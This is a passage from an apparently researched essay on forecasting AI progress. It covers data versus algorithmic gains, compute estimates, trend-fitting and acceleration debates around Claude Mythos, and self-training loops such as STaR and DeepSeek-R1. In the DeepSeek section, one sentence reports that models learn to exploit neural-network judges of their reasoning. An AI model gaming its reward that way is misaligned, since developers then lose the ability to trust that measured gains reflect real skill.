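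Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, and Jerry Han ran an experiment in September 2026 to separate the two sources. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more elaborately filtered.

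They trained models on all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven text collections, using about 3 × 10^18 operations each. They also trained selected combinations at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations, looking for the best balance of parameters and text each time. The training texts differed, so they could not compare the models by loss and instead scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. For each newer recipe or collection, they found the smallest budget that matched the older one's score. If the old version needed 10^19 operations and the new one 10^18, the gain was tenfold.

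At 10^19 operations, six years of better data were equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes to 3.7 times as much (1.24-fold a year). Patel and Han found the two largely independent, since adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each collection of data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both gave a gain of about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains. The total therefore can't be cleanly divided between data and recipes in the 3-to-1 ratio of their separate gains.

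The largest runs in the experiment used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a run of 10^26 operations, and the gains from both data and model design could be different at that scale. Filtering may help small models more than large ones, because small models have little capacity to spare for bad text. Many advances in model design keep very large runs from breaking down or save memory when the model is in use, and an experiment this small does not measure those benefits. Patel and Han think that research on models contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable.

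The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of questions about ordinary English prose. A coding benchmark might have reversed the order. Most combinations in the 49-way comparison had only one training run, and Patel and Han could do only limited tuning of the settings, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars.

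For the argument about self-generated data, the experiment's most important limit is that it did not test machine-written text, new material from human experts, or reinforcement learning. Most of its data collections were selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment is good evidence that better data can be worth a lot of compute, but it measures the value of choosing well from what people have already written.

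### Smaller training runs than forecasters assumed

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from chips, prices and the speed of the models. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had usually been too high and that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

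In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more compute. He had guessed about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 series, but he now thinks it used about half the hardware he had assumed.

Errors like this also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. If a model used a quarter of the compute listed in a forecaster's database, its b in the formula above should be higher by 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23, which is more than nine months of algorithmic progress at the average rate. The trend in b does not change if outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, but if they overestimate it by more for recent models, algorithms have improved faster than the published estimates indicate.

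Forecasts that tie an ability to a fixed size of training run will predict it too late, because the required size keeps shrinking. If an ability takes 10^27 operations this year and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take 1.7 × 10^26 next year and 2.8 × 10^25 the year after. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss is "still a far better metric" than total training compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

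Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that growth in compute would slow by about 2029, as investment or chip manufacturing capacity reached its limit. AI chips already used perhaps 15% of advanced manufacturing capacity, leaving room for fewer than three doublings before the industry would have to build more factories. Kaplan's account suggests that such a slowdown would hold back AI progress less than older forecasts assumed. The effect would be larger if algorithmic gains depend on scale, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

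It may be hard to tell which input caused a change, even from a company's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall would be a delayed gain from ordinary inputs and would end once OpenAI had caught up.

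### How much human text is left

In the latest version of *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for training on the same text more than once. If trends continued, they expected training datasets to become as large as the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032.

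The date depends on how many tokens a developer uses for each parameter. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers often use a much higher ratio because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Nesov now assumes about 60 for the Claude Opus 4 series, counting only the parameters that are active for each token. Patel and Han put the most extreme frontier models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, or 2,000. Since compute is about 6ND, a training run with r tokens per parameter uses about 6D²/r operations, which gives the following figures.

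| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for a run of 10^26 operations | Run that would use 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 operations |
| 60 | 32 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^27 operations |
| 2,000 | 180 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^26 operations |

Kaplan's disclosure makes the shortage look less urgent. At the two lower ratios, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about a tenth of the stock or less. At the highest ratio, it needs more than half, and a run three times as large would use all of the stock.

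Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), trained models on the same text up to many times over and fitted a formula for how much each further pass helps:

D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. Four passes are as useful as one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, so the loss from repeating is small. Sixteen passes are equivalent to only 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times.

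Repetition also limits how strictly developers can filter their data. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of a collection must repeat it ten times to train on as many tokens as before, and by this formula those ten passes are equivalent to only 7.8 passes' worth of new text. Filtering helps only if the improvement in quality outweighs that loss. Patel and Han expect this tradeoff to get worse for large models, which need more text and can tolerate more bad text.

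The stock of web text lacks some useful data. Forethought considers the objection that, to automate a job, developers would need millions of records of people doing it, which could take years or decades to collect. It ultimately found the objection unconvincing, but web text clearly contains few such records.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, each year's largest run needs about 2.1 times as much text as the last. People do not write that much more each year, and repetition and filtering can fill the gap only for a while. Patel and Han warn that if machine-written text adds little, the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. Self-generated data would therefore have to make up for the shortage of new human text before it could speed up progress in pretraining beyond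 the current trend.

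## Extending a trend and detecting a change of slope

Most trend forecasts use data from no more than a few dozen AI models. Before extending the line, a forecaster decides which models to include, how far back to start, what kind of curve to fit and how to measure its errors. Each decision can change the forecast, sometimes by years.

### From scores to a forecast

For time horizons the work has two stages. METR estimates each model's horizon from its results on the tasks, and only then plots the horizons against release dates. Fithian notes that the first stage makes no use of the dates, so the exponential growth on the chart comes from the data and not from the method. The second stage usually fits a line on a logarithmic axis:

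log₂ h = a + t/T

Here h is the horizon, t is the time since a starting date, a is the level at that date and T is the doubling time. A least-squares fit finds the values of a and T that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Putting a future date into the formula gives the forecast.

The choice of starting date can substantially change the estimated doubling time. In METR's January 2026 estimates, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Starting instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which had a horizon of 60 minutes, gives 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days.

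METR fitted the trend from three starting dates, on both its old and its enlarged set of tasks:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old estimates for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The often-quoted figure of about seven months comes from the first row. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, mainly because METR changed the tasks. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR also retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some that were far from the frontier. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times overlap widely (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days).

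Later data have not changed these figures much. A dashboard by Poleg, which uses METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic curves did. METR rejected the S-shaped logistic curve because its early part looks exponential, so until growth slows, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where it will level off. A good exponential fit therefore shows that growth hasn't slowed yet, but it isn't evidence that growth will continue.

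Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the limit of METR's current tasks, and a forecaster wants to know when a later model will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon would have to double log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, times.

| Growth rate | Time from 16 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 24 months |
| Doubling every 131 days | 15 months |
| Tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days) | 12 months |
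| Doubling every 89 days | 10 months |

The tenfold rate comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary on METR's new estimates. The slowest and fastest rates in the table describe the same chart and produce forecasts 14 months apart.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

One way to choose among curves is to hide the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest and see which comes closest to the hidden data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve classification problems.

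Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first data point, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | Changes once, or never |
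| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

METR's time horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, so for this data the exponential curve means the number of doublings per year grows exponentially.

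For ECI, Epoch AI fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. It scored the predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. For example, misses of 1, 2 and 5 points give an error of 3.2, while their plain average is 2.7. Epoch AI measured errors at several forecast lengths and had chosen six months beforehand as the main one.

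The choice of models could have affected the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, either holding it flat between records or drawing a straight line from one record to the next. Using a straight line prevents a company from seeming to progress faster just because it releases models more often. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

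ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all sped up compared with a single straight line fitted from 2023 onward. Across the three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI cautions that the split is not clean, because developers began using more compute to answer each question and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

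WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such limits. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they are weak evidence that progress sped up in other kinds of work.

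The test also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, and nobody fitting a trend in June 2024 would have given reasoning models a separate line, because OpenAI did not release o1-preview until that September. The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but it provides little evidence about whether a forecaster could have predicted the change.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for a single break in each trend and found that ECI began to grow 90% faster in April 2024 and the time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. The April date is five months before the release of o1-preview, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already sped up progress.

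### Why curves that fit equally well give different forecasts

Epoch AI tested how strongly the data supported the top-ranked curve by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, and ranking the curves again. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the top-ranked one, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate.

A forecaster needs precise measurements or a long record to distinguish a small change in slope from a steady trend, but time-horizon measurements are imprecise and the record is short. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is more than two doublings.

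Suppose a model's horizon has doubled six times in two years and now stands at 16 hours. On one curve, every doubling took four months. On the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 5.1 months and ending at 3.0. Over those two years the curves are never as much as half a doubling apart, so measurements as uncertain as METR's could not tell which was right. Their forecasts are very different:

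| Milestone | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 13.5 months | 8 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 14 months |
| No finite value | never | 27 months |

The second curve breaks down before the first reaches a working year. A six-month test like Epoch AI's can rule out curves that are badly wrong, but it can't settle a dispute about three years from now. To settle it, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the bend to continue.

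### Telling a jump from a change of slope

A new model that scores well above the trend may reflect a one-off jump, the start of a steeper line or a continuing acceleration. Only the scores of later models can distinguish between these. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model lands 5 points above the line. The next table shows how far above the old line later models would be if the index had only jumped, if its slope had also risen to 29 points a year, or if the slope had then kept rising by a further 14 points a year each year.

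| Months after the first high score | Jump only | Steeper line | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| 12 | 5 | 19 | 26 |
| 18 | 5 | 26 | 42 |

After six months, accurate scores are enough to distinguish the jump from the other two patterns, but the steeper line and the continuing acceleration are still only 2 points apart. That is about the size of the error in a single score, judging by the intervals Epoch AI gives for recent models on ECI.

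A formula for the standard error of a fitted slope shows how much data a forecaster needs:

standard error = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the typical error in one score, tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. The sum grows quickly as the dates spread out, so waiting longer helps more than adding models to the same period. If σ is 2 points, three models evenly spaced over six months give the slope to within about 11 points a year, at 95% confidence. Six models over a year narrow that to about 5, and twelve models over two years to about 2. A rise in slope from 15 to 23 points a year would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise after six months but fairly clear after a year.

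### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 started an argument of this kind. On AECI, the model improved on Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, by about as much as earlier models had improved in six months. Anthropic fitted the trend twice, placing the break at a different model each time. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The later break leaves little data after it except the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so the second figure mostly reflects how close together those two releases were.

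Whether Mythos was above trend depended on the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported outside estimates that put it on trend on Epoch AI's index (ECI). A reader of the essay pointed out that these estimates were not independent evidence, because analysts had converted them from Anthropic's own scores. The conversion did allow a comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on ECI, so a large gain for Anthropic could be ordinary progress for the field.

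Todd considered four explanations. The first was that the score was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up, in which case later models should fall back toward the old line. The second was that Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute, in which case later models should stay above the line but rise no faster than before. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. The third was that models had learned general skills for long tasks, and the fourth was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Either of these could make progress keep speeding up. Todd found the first two explanations more plausible.

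He expected METR's tasks to help decide the matter. From the relationship between AECI and time horizon, he predicted a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. The test could not measure a 40-hour horizon, because its longest task took people 30 hours.

The next release suggested a one-time jump rather than a change of slope. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and on Anthropic's own chart the new model was back on the earlier trend line. But Opus 4.7 belonged to a different series of models from Mythos, and nine days was too short for it to have benefited from the use of Mythos.

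By autumn there were more models to compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company information. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it as finding that Anthropic's progress on AECI had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the confidence interval for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline starts close to the 2024 break in ECI, so the doubling comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration.

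Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's AECI graph to see which patterns would fit the points. dprkay accepts METR's case against a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. If the old slope was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24 under dprkay's version and 30 if the slope doubled. After a year, the two forecasts would differ by about 6 points, or three months of progress at 24 points a year.

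The slope also depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos models, dprkay gets a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up partly by training on Mythos's outputs, in which case their faster growth is temporary.

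The Mythos episode therefore looks like a jump together with a lasting rise in slope, though the size of each is uncertain. The evidence for the third pattern, in which the slope keeps rising, is weaker. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times, but also says the whole pattern might be noise.

### How past forecasts have done

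Forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 missed in both directions. The best-known is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress speeds up sharply. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), readers compared it with the results available that August. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench would rise from about 64% at publication to 85% by then, but the best model scored about 75%. One reader also interpreted its faster-than-exponential curve as predicting an 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only about an hour.

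In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could produce 8-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress was therefore faster than before, but without the large jump that had seemed possible.

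People who extended the old trend made the opposite mistake. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over 3 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above the old trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent pace was faster. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

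| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, SWE-bench score by August 2025 | 85% | about 75% | too high |
| AI 2027, 80% horizon at the end of 2025 | 4 hours | about 1 hour in February 2026 | too high, by a factor of 4 |
| Greenblatt, 50% horizon thought possible by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | too high, by a factor of 3.5 |
| Seven-month doubling, extended to February 2026 | just over 3 hours | about 12 hours | too low, by a factor of almost 4 |
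| Cotra, 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | beyond the range of METR's tasks | too low, in her own judgment |
| *METR Time Horizons*, growth in 2026 or 2027 | a return to a slower pace | no sign of it on AECI by October 2026 | undecided |

Forecasters who expected a sharp bend in 2025 were too early, while those who extended the pre-2024 trend underestimated growth. Over about a year, forecasts of time horizons were typically off by a factor of about four, or two doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that puts the date of a milestone off by eight months. These few forecasts can't establish a general bias, especially as most concern software and several depend on the same chart.

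A forecast's score also depends on which measurement counts as the outcome. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes, which reduces Greenblatt's error from a factor of 3.5 to 2.2. Using real work as the outcome changes the score much more. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as those OpenAI reported for work inside the company and 114 times as long as Google's, an error of almost seven doublings. Horizons inferred from ECI were also too long, so a forecast that proves too low on METR's tasks may still be too high for the work that people wanted to forecast.

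## How a model's output can become better training data

Premise 1 of the argument for acceleration is that a model with search or a verifier can produce training data that is better than its unaided output. A model learns little or nothing from training on a plain sample of its own answers. Self-training loops that work add a way to find better answers and a way to recognize them.

### Generate, check, select, train

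A data-generation loop has four steps. The model generates many attempts at a task. A verifier checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on a program. The developer selects the attempts that passed, or gives the better ones more weight. Training on these attempts then makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of tries. In 64 independent tries, it has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of finding at least one solution. With a perfect verifier, the developer can keep the correct solutions, about three on average, and discard the other 61 or so tries. A model trained on those solutions and thousands like them from other problems could learn to succeed on most first tries, even though every example came from a model that usually failed.

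*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes this as exploring and then selecting. Random sampling produces varied attempts, but a verifier is needed to identify which are right. The variety matters because the verifier has nothing to choose from if the model gives the same answer every time.

Real verifiers make mistakes. If one passes every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

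share right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p and f both at 5%, the 64 tries yield on average 3.2 right answers and 3.0 wrong ones that pass. The accepted set is 51% right, about ten times the share in the model's raw output, but nearly half of it is still wrong.

| Success rate per try | At least one right answer in 64 tries | Accepted answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | Accepted answers that are right, if 0.1% of wrong ones pass |
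|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% | 51% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 9% | 83% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones, because wrong answers to hard problems greatly outnumber right ones. Hard problems are also the ones from which a model has the most left to learn.

The kind of mistake also matters. Li and colleagues point out that random errors tend to cancel out in training, while systematic ones accumulate. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, a model that imitated the accepted set perfectly would be right 51% of the time, but the verifier would accept all its remaining mistakes, so checking its answers again would remove none of them.

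### Search as the teacher

The loop is older than large language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It has two players. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move immediately. The expert is a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before it picks one. Each round goes as follows:

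1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position for a stronger move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the search toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

In Anthony and colleagues' first test, the expert was a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice, a network trained on the expert's choices, won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. The researchers then put a trained network inside the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations alone gave it a win rate of only 56%. The gap between apprentice and expert limits how much each round can improve the apprentice, because the new apprentice imitates the expert and can at best be expected to match it.

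AlphaGo Zero applied the same idea to Go, starting from random play. In the method that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe, one network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (p) and a prediction of who will win (v). A search of 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds of thinking, then produces its own probabilities (π), based on how often it visited each move. Once the game is over, the rules give the actual winner (z, which is +1 or −1). Training reduces this quantity:

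loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the network's prediction of the winner. The middle term, summed over the possible moves, pulls the network's move probabilities toward the search's. The last term keeps the network's weights (θ) from growing too large. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the network's probability toward 60%. The next search then tries that move sooner, which leaves more simulations for looking further ahead.

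The finished program lets us measure premise 1 directly. Silver and colleagues rated players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network scored 3,055 when choosing moves by itself and 5,185 with five seconds of search, a gap so large that the network alone would almost never win. So even at the end of training, search produced far better moves than the network's first choices. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the method's power to not being limited by human knowledge. The research paper supports this view with a comparison in which a network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but played worse.

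Generating better training data is unusually easy in Go because the program can simulate any move exactly and the rules determine who won. Language models rarely have either advantage, so most of their training loops use repeated attempts at a problem instead of tree search, and check the results against an answer key instead of the rules of a game.

### Reasoning that reaches the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind. They started with the language model GPT-J, about ten worked examples, and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. They trained the original model on that reasoning, used the trained model to generate new reasoning, and repeated this until performance stopped improving.

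In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so it eventually stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model the right answer as a hint and asking for reasoning that leads to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, a model trained with STaR scored 72.5%. The same model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, scored 60.0%, and a model 30 times as large trained that way scored 73.0%. On this benchmark, STaR's use of written reasoning therefore raised the score about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size.

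STaR checks a model's final answers but not its reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five choices per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If a model reasoned soundly on 30% of the questions and guessed on the rest, about a third of the reasoning STaR kept would be invented justification for a lucky guess.

STaR also throws away every failed attempt. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that a later method, V-STaR, uses the failures to train a verifier alongside the model, which improved accuracy on code and mathematics tests by 4 to 17%.

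### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the model's failed attempts directly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually complete account of its method. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, its pretrained model, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, with no human demonstrations of how to reason. Simple rules set the reward, such as whether the final number matched the reference answer or the program passed its tests, and the model earned a second reward for following the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

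For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek compared each answer's reward (r) with those of the other 15:

advantage = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaving format aside, the advantages come out like this:

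| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.9 | −0.3 |
| 8 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always solves. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is under 2%.

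The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek named the trained model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The method needs few human-written examples but a great deal of computing. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a stage of training for Alibaba's Qwen-3 that used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still being solvable by it. Finding such questions takes extensive filtering and many trial runs, so the small number of questions understates how much computing the method needs.

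### Making data for a successor

In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), the pseudonymous writer gwern suggested that developers build reasoning models largely to make training data, writing that "much of the point of a model like o1 is not to deploy it". When OpenAI's o1 eventually reaches a right answer, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the cleaned-up version. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers possible outcomes ranging from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model makes the data for the next.

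DeepSeek's account closely fits gwern's description. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used it to generate training data for a better-behaved model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times each, kept the readable solutions with correct answers, and had people and another model edit them. It trained a model on these solutions, then with more reinforcement learning, and used that model to generate about 600,000 more examples of correct reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, trained on the whole set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

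DeepSeek tested the model at each stage, which makes it possible to compare the model that generated the 600,000 examples with the one trained on them:

| Test | Model that made the examples | Model trained on them | Final DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

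The trained model did slightly better than its source on three of the four tests, as premise 1 predicts. The final model's gain over R1-Zero on AIME was also small, at less than 2 points. The big jump in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, and the generated examples mostly transferred that ability to a model that was easier to use.

The American laboratories have disclosed less. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also from SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the gains over those 18 months came from post-training. They also write that OpenAI pools data from its training programs and feeds it into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Records of agents' earlier attempts at tasks go back into training in the same way. This is an analysts' account, not a disclosure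 by OpenAI, and it does not show how much o1's solutions contributed to o3. There is good evidence that developers train new models on the output of older ones, but not that this is the main reason they build reasoning models.

### Tasks written by models

A loop also needs a steady supply of problems, and models increasingly help make them. Kourabi and Patel describe two methods of making programming problems, which they think are close to what the leading companies do.

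SWE-rebench collected about 450,000 human-written code changes proposed on GitHub and looked for ones that fixed a problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the system then ran the tests. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the human fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original collection.

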